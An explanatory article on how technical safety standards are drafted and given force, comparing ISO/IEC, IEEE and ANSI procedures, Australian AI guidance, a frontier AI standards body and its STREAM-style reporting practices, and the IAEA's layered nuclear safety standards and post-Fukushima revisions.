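# How AI safety standards are written: from principles to recommended practices and directions for further development

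## What a standard is and the kinds of statement it contains

A technical standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, recommendations or methods for repeated use. Some standards fix a dimension, such as the size of a shipping container or a sheet of paper. Others describe how a laboratory should measure the strength of steel, or what records a factory should keep of its own quality checks. A standards body drafts and publishes such documents under its own procedural rules. The largest include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national bodies, one per country, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association.

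Standards for artificial intelligence are recent. In 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. People who draft AI standards often start from broad aims, for example that developers should be transparent about risk. Much of the drafting consists of making these aims specific enough for a company to carry out and for an outsider to check.

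### How a voluntary document gets its force

Publishing a standard does not make it mandatory, because the standards body cannot fine anyone or take a product off the market. A standard gains force when someone with the power to impose requirements refers to it.

Legislators can name a standard in a statute or regulation, which makes it illegal for a firm to depart from it. European law also has a less strict method, under which a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the matching legal duty. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Trade law favours international standards over national ones. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in the *Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook for their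 committees.

A contract can also make a standard binding, because a buyer can require conformity as a condition of purchase. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a 2024 government document built around ten "guardrails", creates no new legal duties. But in *The 10 guardrails*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advises organisations that buy AI systems to agree on risk management, monitoring and human oversight with their suppliers, and to write what they agree into the contract. A supplier who signs is then bound by those terms. Buyers and regulators who rely on a standard usually also want proof that an organisation has met it. Conformity assessment, a check by the organisation itself or a third party, is meant to provide that proof.

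Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a customer ignores a standard. Fire insurers had a stake in the safety of electrical equipment in the 1890s, and they backed the Chicago testing laboratory that became UL. In court, a judge deciding whether a firm took reasonable care may look at what the relevant standard recommended. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, warned drafters that judges and contractual partners may conclude that a firm knew what a standard contained and had to observe it. They therefore urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary, and to consider leaving it out if it is not.

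### Principles, recommended practices and directions for development

Texts on AI risk mix three kinds of statement. A principle states what somebody should achieve without saying how, such as "developers should be transparent about risk." A recommended practice is an action that a standard advises as a way to meet a principle, and it is specific enough to carry out and check. Under the transparency principle, a standard might recommend that before releasing a model, developers publish the tests they ran, the results, and the name of the person who approved the release. A direction for development identifies a need for which no practice is yet settled enough to recommend, such as a way to tell how well a laboratory test predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary use.

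Principles, recommended practices and directions for further development have different weaknesses. A principle can last for decades because it commits nobody to anything in particular. A recommended practice may turn out to be wrong, or go out of date when the technology changes. Nobody can breach a direction for further development, so a committee can conveniently use one to cover a subject on which its members disagree. Directions matter most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because its practices are the newest.

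Many sentences in real standards mix more than one kind of statement. One of the Australian guardrails advises organisations to tell users about AI-generated content, with labelling and watermarking among the options, and to "evolve these approaches as new solutions become available". Labelling is a practice that a company can adopt today, but the clause about new solutions implies that the available methods are not good enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids some of this mixing by publishing its safety principles, requirements and guides as three separate levels of document.

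### How the wording marks the difference

Standards bodies indicate the strength of a statement mainly through its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which allows no deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, the preferred option among several. "May" marks a permission. The word "mandatory" causes confusion because the standard itself is voluntary. A "shall" binds only those who claim to conform to the standard, or whom a law or contract obliges to conform. A company that does not follow a recommendation can still claim conformity, although it may have to explain why.

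Drafters also separate normative text from informative text. Normative text contains the provisions, which are requirements, recommendations and permissions. Informative text gives background, examples or explanation, and nobody can conform to it or violate it.

Some standards bodies mark this difference in the document type printed on the cover. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA) defines a "standard" as a document with mandatory requirements, a "recommended practice" as one that presents procedures IEEE prefers, and a "guide" as one that suggests alternative approaches without a clear-cut recommendation. IEEE can issue any of the three as a trial-use document, which is in effect for at most three years.

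ISO and IEC grade their documents by how mature the subject is and how much agreement the committee has reached. Only P-members, the national bodies that have committed to participate actively, can vote in a committee; O-members observe.

| ISO/IEC document | When a committee uses it | Content | Vote needed to publish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Members agree on the technical content | Normative provisions | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years |
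| Technical Specification | The subject is still developing, or agreement on a full standard has failed | May include normative provisions | Two-thirds of P-members voting | First review within five years |
| Publicly Available Specification | The market needs something urgently | May include normative provisions | Simple majority of P-members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
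| Technical Report | Members want to publish a survey, the state of the art, or the reasons behind a requirement | Informative only | Simple majority of P-members voting | First review within five years |

ISO and IEC allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard. The format is therefore useful in a field where experts have several plausible methods and no grounds yet for choosing among them.

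### The path of a draft

Until recently, ISO and IEC worked under partly different procedures. ISO (2026) announced in a May 2026 circular that a single rulebook would apply to both from 5 October that year. The stages below follow that rulebook.

When a subject is too immature for a timetable, a committee can register it as a preliminary work item, which has no target dates, and study it. This is the nearest procedural equivalent of a direction for development. Such items could once stay on the programme indefinitely, but now any item that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months is automatically removed.

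The proposal can come from a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations, among others. The proposer explains why the standard is needed, supplies at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. P-members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five in committees with 17 or more P-members) must promise experts for the work. A negative vote without a stated reason does not count.

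Next, experts in a working group write the working draft. When they agree on it, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for a consultation of 8 to 16 weeks, which is the main stage for comments. The committee's secretariat compiles the comments, and the committee has to respond to every one. In this step, called comment resolution, drafters accept, modify or reject each comment, and in some bodies they give written reasons. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus.

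Consensus here is a technical term for general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned, after the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity. Opponents have a right to be heard, but ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leadership has considerable discretion because the judgement is entirely theirs, including whose interests count as "concerned". A dissatisfied national body can appeal, and if the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

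At the enquiry stage, all national bodies, including those outside the committee, receive the draft for a 12-week vote. During this time, many of them hold a public comment period at home, when outsiders can submit objections and proposals, and then decide which to pass on. A body that votes against the draft must give technical reasons, and no body may make a yes vote conditional on changes. After the vote, the secretariat circulates a report with all the comments and its own observation on each.

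If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee usually prepares a final draft, and national bodies vote on it for six weeks with the same thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes at this point, so the committee holds comments for the next review. If the final draft fails, the committee can rework it, publish it as a Technical Specification or drop the project.

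The ballots and consultations take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting time for drafting or answering comments. The new rules allow 36 months from the start of a project to the approval stage, with one extension of up to a year. The central office cancels projects that miss this deadline. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. To save time, a committee can shorten the proposal ballot to eight weeks, skip the committee draft, or produce one of the lesser documents in the table instead.

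Each published document carries a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay unchanged. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document. The date can be up to five years away for a first edition and up to 12 years away after each confirmation, though the committee may start a revision at any time. According to ISO, from May 2027 this arrangement replaces the older systematic review.

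Outsiders can see only part of the process because journalists are not allowed to attend meetings and participants may not comment publicly on the positions others took there.

### ANSI's procedural rules

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards but writes none itself. It approves a document as an American National Standard if the developer has followed the procedural rules in ANSI's *Essential Requirements*. Four of these rules recur in discussions of AI standards.

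Openness means that anyone directly and materially affected by the standard can take part without paying unreasonable fees or joining an organisation. For balance, the developer sorts participants into interest categories, such as producers, users and general interest, and tries to keep any one category from dominating the voting group. For safety standards, the traditional limit is one-third of the members per category. Drafters must consider each written objection and tell the objector, in writing, what they decided and why. Unresolved objections go to the voting members, who can change their votes in response. Anyone harmed by a decision can appeal, first to the developer and eventually to ANSI.

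At the start of a project, the information technology laboratory of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) must announce the planned standard, identify the stakeholders it is likely to affect directly, and list the interest categories that will vote on it. The announcement opens a 30-day comment period. If an affected outsider writes in that time to ask for more information or to discuss the proposal, the laboratory must reply in writing within 30 days of the comment deadline.

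Such rules have legal as well as ethical origins. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces them to antitrust law, international trade law, public procurement requirements and the norms of the institutions themselves. Antitrust law is relevant because competitors who meet to agree on product requirements may be writing a useful standard or shutting out a rival. An open, balanced procedure is evidence that they are not shutting out a rival.

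ISO and ANSI balance different groups. In ISO, countries vote, and an affected company or charity must first persuade its national body. Under ANSI's rules, interest groups hold the votes, and an affected outsider can object directly. Neither method guarantees that the people most exposed to a technology have the time and expertise to take part.

### Whether principles change conduct

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) examined why these principles might change little. He noted that the initiatives were converging on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics, and he found four supports that made principles work in medicine but that AI development lacked.

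Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and owe the patient legal duties, whereas a private AI developer owes its main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association has revised its code since 1847, and scandals have often led to more exact ethical rules. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with no common account of good conduct. Hospitals and professional societies have tested ways of putting principles into daily practice, through ethics committees, licensing and precedent, and medicine has robust legal and professional means of holding practitioners to account.

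Of Mittelstadt's arguments, the one about translation bears most directly on standards. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, which reasonable people define in incompatible ways. Everyone can sign a principle that contains such a word, and the disagreement appears only when someone writes down what to do. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on a principle does not carry over to the norms and requirements that people derive from it. Each step needs its own justification, so a committee that turns "fairness" into a numerical test has to defend that test and cannot rely on wide support for the word.

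Those who defend principles mostly accept the diagnosis but dispute how much follows from it. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, describes the gap between principles and practice as large, but treats shared principles as a common framework that makes it easier for people to design AI together. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes a method for auditing AI inside companies in which principles have a more specific role. Before a system is released, auditors examine it against the company's declared principles and frame their risk analysis around ways it could fail to meet them. On this view, principles define the purpose of practices. An auditor who knows a practice's purpose can notice when a company has completed the paperwork without achieving that purpose, or when a new kind of system calls for a different practice.

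This reply works only where the principle is definite enough to rule something out. If "fairness" can justify two opposite tests, the auditor cannot use it to decide which test serves the purpose, and Mittelstadt's objection still applies. Standards can supply much of the method and some of the shared norms that he found missing. They cannot give a company a duty to the public or punish it for misconduct, so they depend on the laws, contracts and courts that refer to them to do this.

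Survey evidence fits the view that agreeing with principles takes little effort. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but 29% had been able to implement responsible AI practices. The figures don't identify the cause of this gap, but a lack of written practices was probably not the only cause, because a detailed voluntary standard had been available to Australian organisations since September 2024.

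### One principle in three Australian texts

In 2019 the Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles, and it rewrote the same ideas twice within six years. Under the eighth principle, accountability, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be identifiable and answerable for its outcomes, and human oversight should be possible. The principle doesn't specify what an outsider should ask a company for.

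The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) followed on 5 September. It is government guidance, whereas ISO standards are approved by committee ballot. Its first guardrail is to "establish, implement and publish an accountability process", with governance, internal capability and a strategy for complying with regulation. Twenty-one numbered actions give the details. The department also labelled each group of actions with the ethics principles it serves, and accountability appears under at least six of the ten guardrails. The labels show what a practice is for, but they do not supply the separate justification that Mittelstadt asked for at each step.

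An auditor can check much of this. For example, an organisation should keep an inventory of its AI systems that names the people accountable for each, and an accountable person must authorise deployment after reviewing test results. Other actions are still vague. Leaders should provide "sufficient resources" and staff the relevant roles with "appropriately empowered and skilled people", but the actions give no measure of what is sufficient or appropriate. Although the guardrail's title includes the word "publish", none of its 21 actions involves publishing anything. They refer instead to documenting and communicating, mostly inside the organisation.

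The guardrails use verbs more loosely than ISO or IEEE would allow. They are voluntary, yet they contain "must", "should", "commit to" and plain commands. Under guardrail 8, developers "should supply" information to the organisations that deploy their systems, while deployers "are required to share" information with their suppliers. A reader used to the distinction between "shall" and "should" would conclude that deployers have the stronger duty, which may not be what the drafters meant.

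The National AI Centre, a government body, published *Guidance for AI adoption* in October 2025. The guidance sets out six practices, the first of which shortens the earlier wording on accountability to "Decide who is accountable". The others are to understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The Centre said it had condensed the ten guardrails, removed redundant language and widened the audience to include developers as well as deployers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the change as a response to companies that wanted clearer, simpler and more actionable advice.

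The new wording is easier to check than either predecessor in one respect, because a small business can say in a minute whether it has decided who is accountable. But the title no longer mentions a published process or a compliance strategy, and a company could satisfy it by naming someone with no authority. Guardrail 9 covered records that allow third parties to assess compliance, and guardrail 7 covered a way to challenge decisions. Neither has its own practice among the six. The National AI Centre sets out the six practices in detail in a companion document, so how much an outsider can verify depends on which of the two versions a company says it follows.

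## Guidelight: a small organisation that publishes frontier AI standards

Guidelight AI Standards is a private organisation that writes standards for developers of frontier AI. Steven Adler and Page Hedley, who both used to work at OpenAI, announced it on 19 May 2026. Its first two standards cover transparency and control. Companies do not vote on what it publishes, whereas they would in a trade body or in the industry-run standards organisation planned for 2027.

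Guidelight also works on checking what companies do. Joseph Kwon works there on "standards and assessments" for safe development practices, according to *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*, his profile on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme. He previously worked in threat modelling, AI governance and machine learning research.

### Expert support in place of a vote

The founders describe each standard as a set of concrete, expert-supported practices that serve a principle. ISO also relies on experts to write its drafts, but national bodies then vote on them. Guidelight has no such vote, so it has to rely on the experts' support instead.

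An expert may support a practice for large companies but not for small ones, or may support it because it is common, without evidence that it reduces risk. Readers can weigh the support only if they know who the experts are, what exactly they endorsed and whether anyone disagreed. Mittelstadt thought each step from a principle to a practice needs this justification.

Some subjects still have few practices for experts to support. After the announcement, the philosopher Toby Ord publicly suggested standards on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Adler replied that more standards were planned. A company could already report how much of its research its models carry out. It is much harder to say when the company should slow down, or how people should supervise research they can no longer follow. A standard on recursive self-improvement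 would probably have to list these questions as directions for development.

### STREAM and the reporting of dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, an earlier standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025), shows how far drafters can develop the principle that developers should be transparent about risk. It covers how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers usually publish these results in a model report, a document that accompanies a new model.

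McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies on STREAM, which is meant to help developers present their results and outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail. It includes model examples and a three-page template, so that developers can fill in a form rather than interpret a principle.

The table lists six of the things STREAM advises developers to report. For each, it gives a way an outsider could check the information and something the outsider still could not tell from the report.

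| What the developer reports | How an outsider could check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which results would indicate or rule out a dangerous capability | Compare the actual score with the stated threshold | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| An example of a test question and its answer | Ask a biologist or chemist whether it is relevant and difficult | Whether the other questions are similar |
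| The exact version of the model tested, and which safeguards were active | Compare it with the version on sale | Whether the company's account is accurate |
| How the testers tried to get the best performance from the model | Repeat the test with the same tools and instructions | Whether a more skilled tester would get more out of the model |
| The scores, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty | See whether the range of likely scores crosses the threshold | Whether the company left out other tests |
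| How human experts performed on the same test, or why there is no such comparison | Look at how many people took part and what their qualifications were | Whether they had enough time and motivation |

These details can change how a reader interprets a result. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% as a sign of danger and reports that its model scored 55%, apparently below the threshold. If the report also gives a margin of error of eight points, the reader can see that the true score could be above 60%. If it adds that the testers left the model's safeguards on, the reader can see that the score may reflect the model's refusals more than its knowledge.

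A reader with some expertise can make most of these checks from the report alone. Confirming which version the developer tested, or whether it left out an unwelcome result, requires access to the company's records. A reporting standard therefore makes outside audits easier but cannot replace them.

A company could also follow every item in STREAM and still report on a poor test, because STREAM concerns what developers disclose. A full account of an easy multiple-choice quiz does not make the quiz informative about weapons, but it does allow critics to see the quiz's weakness and point it out. It is harder to work out how much a model with a given score would help a real attacker, who also needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Developers can report their reasoning, but there is no settled method for estimating the risk from the score, so a standard should list such a method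 among its directions for development.

STREAM was easier to specify than a general transparency standard because it is much narrower. Its drafters could start with a known kind of test and ask what a reader would need to know about it. A general standard also has to cover incidents, internal decisions, and models that a company uses but has not released. Publishing some of this information can do harm, for example by revealing a security weakness, so drafters have to decide what to make public and what to show only to auditors.

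### Speed and legitimacy

A small organisation can publish a standard as soon as its own staff are satisfied with it, whereas an ISO project may take three years to reach the approval stage. A small organisation can also recommend a practice that every large developer dislikes. For example, a standard might recommend that companies publish serious internal disagreements about whether a model was safe to release. Developers with votes on a committee could object that this would discourage staff from speaking openly, and the committee might soften or drop the recommendation. Guidelight can consider the same objection and still keep it in the standard.

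But the objection might be correct. A private publisher, unlike a developer under ANSI's rules, does not have to answer objectors or offer an appeal unless it adopts such a rule itself. If Guidelight rejected a company's argument that a practice would expose security information, the company could complain in public, but no independent panel would decide who was right. Nor would a panel hear a charity that found the same practice too weak.

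The best-known arguments for private standards depend on such procedures existing. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) draws on the record of standards for earlier digital technologies to argue that private standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI, given the practical obstacles to an ideal system. But the standards it defends are voluntary consensus standards, which many different parties develop in an open process. Guidelight's documents are private and voluntary but are not written through that process, so the success of consensus standards is not evidence that Guidelight's documents will work as well.

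The missing procedure also has legal consequences. Since 1996, US law has directed federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. A text that one organisation publishes on its own authority does not qualify for this preference.

However, an open process does not guarantee a fair result in frontier AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they employ many of the people who understand them. They can afford to send staff to meetings for years, which most charities and universities cannot. Rules requiring a balance of interests limit how many votes the companies hold, but not their advantage in expertise or how much of the draft they write. Experts outside the companies can offer a draft that does not start from the companies' existing practices.

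The two approaches can also work in sequence. A small publisher can write down a practice early and see whether companies manage to carry it out. A national body could then use the text as the outline for an ISO proposal, which would go through public comment and voting. Mistakes in the early version would do less harm because no law refers to it.

### Reputation and investors

Guidelight cannot require anyone to follow its standards, so adoption depends largely on companies' concern for their reputation and on pressure from investors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has already tried to use reputation in this way by publishing grades for AI companies' safety efforts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators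 in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research and company disclosures, and the institute also sent the companies a survey.

Five of the nine companies completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, but the reviewers could still give them bad grades based on public material. Their failure to respond suggests that reputation influences some companies more than others, and a company that ignores a survey may also ignore a voluntary standard.

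The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival. Axios noted that the institute credited companies for some work in this area, including research on how models function internally and monitoring of models' written reasoning. A company that gets a low grade learns that it is doing badly, but not necessarily what to do next. A standard can be more useful here, because a company that has failed to carry out a specific practice knows what to change, and journalists know what to ask about.

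The same report described companies retreating from their own safety pledges. A company could drop an outside standard just as easily, but others would be more likely to notice. A company can weaken its own policy by rewriting it and presenting the new version as an update, but it cannot rewrite a standard that belongs to someone else. If it has publicly said that it follows a particular edition, outsiders can compare its conduct with that edition even after the company changes its mind.

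Investors can apply more direct pressure by asking whether a company follows a standard before they put money into it, and by writing the answer into the investment agreement. However, investors mainly want to avoid losses to the company, and some of the worst risks from AI would fall on people who own no part of it. An investor has good reason to care about a practice that prevents lawsuits, but less reason to pay for one that protects the public from harm for which no court would hold the company liable. Investors competing for shares in a successful developer may also hesitate to set conditions that their rivals would not.

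Both kinds of pressure depend on someone checking whether a company follows the standard. If Guidelight assessed companies against its own standards, its staff would quickly learn which practices were too vague to check and could rewrite them. But the same organisation would write the rules, interpret them and announce who had broken them. A company that disputed its assessment would have a stronger case for asking for an independent assessor than a company that merely disliked the standard.

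## Nuclear safety: the IAEA's three levels of standard

Unlike Guidelight, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, takes years to publish a standard, because officials from its member states review each draft several times. The agency's statute, in force since 1957, authorises it to set safety standards for the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Rostechnadzor (2025), Russia's nuclear regulator, counts more than 130 of these standards, on subjects from the design of power stations to the transport of radioactive material.

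The standards bind the IAEA in its own work and states in projects that it assists, according to an agency training overview (IAEA, 2024). Otherwise, states can choose whether to adopt them. CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator, reports that most states use them as a benchmark when they write or change their own rules. A requirement therefore usually applies to a power company through national law, enforced by a regulator that can shut down its plant.

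### Principles, requirements and guides

The top level, the Safety Fundamentals, is a single document from 2006 with one objective and ten principles. One principle is that the organisation running a facility has prime responsibility for its safety. The second level consists of seven general and seven specific volumes of Safety Requirements, which use "shall". The Safety Guides on the third level use "should" and recommend ways to meet the requirements, but a designer may use a different method that also meets them.

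The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, gives final approval to the Fundamentals and the Requirements. Guides need only the Director General's approval once the committees have finished with them. Governments have more reason to want a vote on the Fundamentals and Requirements because states are most likely to copy them into national law.

Slides by the IAEA (2011) describe the years from 1974 to 1996 as a "bottom-up" period, in which the agency collected safety practices and worked out the requirements behind them. It issued three separate sets of fundamentals in that time and unified them only in 2006. In AI the principles came first, so drafters have had to derive practices from them instead of looking for the principles behind existing practices, as nuclear engineers could.

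### Fourteen steps to publication

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a manual for the agency's staff, divides the work on a standard into 14 steps. First, an agency technical officer writes a document preparation profile, a proposal that explains why the agency needs the standard and what it will cover. The officer must attach an analysis of user feedback if the standard is a revision, or an analysis of gaps in the existing documents if it is new.

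An internal committee checks the profile, which then goes to one or more of six review committees made up of experts from member states. These committees cover nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport, emergency preparedness and security. Finally, the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior officials from national regulators, decides whether the project can start.

Outside experts then draft the text with the technical officer at a series of consultancy meetings. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026) for a new edition of the reactor design standard estimates the effort at 400 expert-weeks. That allows for ten week-long meetings of up to 20 experts, plus an average of one week's work per expert between meetings.

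Once the internal committee and the review committees have cleared a draft, the agency posts it online and member states have 120 days to comment. The agency expects each state to consult its own stakeholders and send a summary of their views, so companies and charities have no direct say, as in ISO. Some international organisations can comment as observers, but if they contradict a member state, the technical officer must give precedence to the state.

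Commenters use a standard form. The form for the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* draft on commissioning and operation has columns for the paragraph number, the proposed new text and the reason. The technical officer uses the remaining columns to record the decision on each comment and, if it was modified or rejected, the reason.

A table by the IAEA (2022) shows how this works in practice. The agency had proposed a guide to demonstrating the safety of innovative reactor technology. The UK regulator did not object but warned that the scope ran from single components to whole reactors, so the guide might grow too large or become too general to add value. According to the table, the drafters responded by adding text to clarify the scope. Readers have to compare the two versions to judge whether this solved the problem. Outsiders can do this because GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation,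 collects drafts and comment tables on public web pages such as *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Reactor Designs*.

After the states have commented, the review committees see the draft again, and this time they are supposed to discuss only how the technical officer handled the comments. An editor also checks the text for clarity and consistency, and the editor's duties include rewording or deleting statements likely to have "adverse political, financial or other consequences" for the agency. The committees receive a list of the editor's substantial changes, so they can object if a deletion weakens the standard. The Commission then endorses the text, and Requirements go on to the Board.

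The manual gives a minimum time for each step. For a volume of Requirements, the minimums add up to about 32 to 44 months, depending mainly on how long the drafting takes. Actual projects can take much longer. The internal committee approved the profile for the new reactor design standard in July 2025, and the agency plans to publish the standard in the second quarter of 2031.

According to Rostechnadzor, the Commission supported speeding this up at its December 2025 meeting by replacing the two stages of review with one and cutting the review period from 120 days to 60. This would save months, but if the second committee review is dropped, the process would lose its main check on whether the technical officer dealt fairly with objections.

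### From preventing accidents to calculating a temperature

The eighth principle in the Fundamentals calls for all practical efforts to prevent nuclear and radiation accidents and to limit their consequences. An inspector could not check a plant against that sentence alone. According to the accompanying text, the primary method is defence in depth, which means putting several layers of protection between a fault and the public.

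The design standard, the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), makes this an obligation. Requirement 7 of its 82 requirements is that a plant's design shall incorporate defence in depth, and that the levels shall be independent of each other as far as practicable. There are five levels. In the case of a pump that circulates cooling water, they work roughly as follows:

1. Careful design and manufacture make it unlikely that the pump will break down.
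2. If it does begin to fail, instruments detect the fault and control systems correct it.
3. If that fails, emergency systems cool the reactor.
4. If the fuel is damaged anyway, the containment building and other equipment limit the release of radioactive material.
5. If material escapes, the authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby.

Independence matters because a single flood could disable both the ordinary pump and the emergency one, which would remove two levels at once.

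The IAEA's Safety Guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends how designers can show that the levels would work. Engineers assume a specific fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, then calculate how temperatures and pressures would change and compare them with fixed limits. The analysis covers normal operation, foreseeable disturbances, the accidents the designers planned for, and more severe conditions. For the accidents the designers planned for, engineers usually make pessimistic assumptions, for example that one more safety component fails at the same time.

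Nuclear drafters can often use calculations to supply the justification that Mittelstadt asked for. In the 1970s, for example, the US regulator limited the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) when a reactor loses its coolant, because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and becomes brittle. If a designer prefers a method that the guide does not recommend, the designer and the regulator can both calculate whether it keeps the tubes below the limit.

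Some requirements go years without a Safety Guide. For example, designers must "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could cause an early or large release of radioactive material, which means showing that the sequence is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. The IAEA issued a technical document in 2016 to help states interpret the newer concepts in the design standard, but it did not publish a Safety Guide on practical elimination until 2024. Before that, regulators had no agreed recommendation on what counted as "extremely unlikely".

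### The revisions after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The IAEA was then preparing a new edition of its design standard. According to Gasparini's training course presentation, *Safety Design Requirements* (2015), the agency published this edition on 20 February 2012, although the text reflected experience only up to 2010. On the same day, the chairs of the review committees began a two-day meeting on how to amend it. An IAEA working document (2012) lists the five volumes of Requirements that had priority, which covered government and regulation, choice of site, design, operation and safety assessment.

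The IAEA (2013) drafted the amendments in a table that set each lesson from the accident beside the current text and the proposed change. It asked member states to comment by 30 November 2013. The Commission received the texts for final review in July 2014, and the Board later approved them. According to the IAEA's annual report, the revised design standard came out in February 2016, almost five years after the accident.

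Among other changes, the amendments strengthened the requirements on safety margins. According to the IAEA (2025), the revised volume on safety assessment puts more weight on a plant's margin to withstand external events. Designers also have to avoid "cliff-edge effects", in which a slightly worse event has much worse consequences. For example, a wave just below the top of a sea wall does no harm, but one just above it can flood the emergency generators.

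The IAEA (2016) said that the review had found "no significant areas of weakness" and had led to a small set of amendments. This is a mild verdict after three meltdowns, and it came from the organisation that publishes the standards. However, a good standard cannot protect a plant if the operator and the regulator do not apply it, and Japan was free not to adopt the agency's texts. According to *Introduction of the Amendment of IAEA Safety Requirements* (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2015), the action plan that states approved in September 2011 called on the agency to improve the implementation of its standards as well as strengthen them.

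National regulators acted before the revised texts were ready. European regulators carried out "stress tests" of their plants, and the US regulator ordered plants to prepare for events beyond those in their original designs. The slow revision was tolerable because regulators could act in the meantime.

### How the agency recorded gaps for new reactors

New technology can expose gaps in safety standards before any accident happens. Most of the experience behind the IAEA's standards comes from large, land-based, water-cooled reactors. The agency counted more than 80 new designs under development. Some are small modular reactors, which manufacturers can assemble largely in factories, and some are cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt.

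More than 150 experts from thirty countries examined whether the standards fit these designs. They reviewed over 90 standards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA publication assesses applicability of current safety standards to innovative technologies*. The agency had completed the review by December 2021, as slides by the IAEA (2021) show, but took almost two more years to publish the results.

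The reviewers used a conventional water-cooled reactor as the reference case. They listed how each new type differed from it, using published literature and detailed questionnaires to developers, and regulators checked the list. The reviewers then compared each difference with the text of the standards. In the resulting report, the IAEA sorts the provisions into those that apply, those that may not apply, and those with a "gap", meaning they do not fully cover some aspect of a new design.

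Most of the standards were applicable, but some relied on assumptions that had held only because existing plants were so similar.

| What the standards assume | A design that differs | What drafters still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The worst accidents involve a melted core | Reactors whose developers consider core melting irrelevant | What counts as a severe accident, and which measure of risk should replace the frequency of core damage |
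| A plant stays at one site | Floating and other transportable plants | How to plan for an emergency during transport |
| The future operator can oversee manufacture | Reactors that a factory builds before anyone knows who will own or run them | How the operator can later show that the manufacturer took responsibility for safety |
| Staff run the plant on site | Plants with remote or autonomous operation | What remote monitoring and intervention should involve |
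| Workers dismantle the plant where it stands | Reactors that go to a central facility for dismantling | Who is responsible, and how to do the work safely |

The reviewers concluded that the present wording could, in some cases, produce incorrect results if applied to a new design without considering its intent. This supports the earlier argument that auditors need to know what a practice is for. An engineer who knows only that core damage must be rare has no guidance for a reactor in which core damage means something different.

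The report is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a list of directions for development. It is not a standard, and the agency states that its guidance represents expert opinion, not a consensus of all member states. It does not rate the importance of each gap or propose solutions. Summary tables show how many issues affect each standard, but the reviewers warn that even a few could require a great deal of work. Leaving out ratings and solutions made it easier to publish a complete list, but left the committees to decide what to work on first.

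They have begun to do so. Drafters of the new edition of the design standard will sort the existing requirements into three groups. They will leave a requirement alone if it already suits every type of reactor, and adjust its wording if it nearly does. If it suits only land-based, water-cooled plants, they will keep it and write equivalents for other types. The guide on innovative technology, whose scope worried the UK regulator in 2022, is meant to cover areas where existing standards do not apply or are insufficient. It was still a draft in 2025, with comments due by 1 August, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*.

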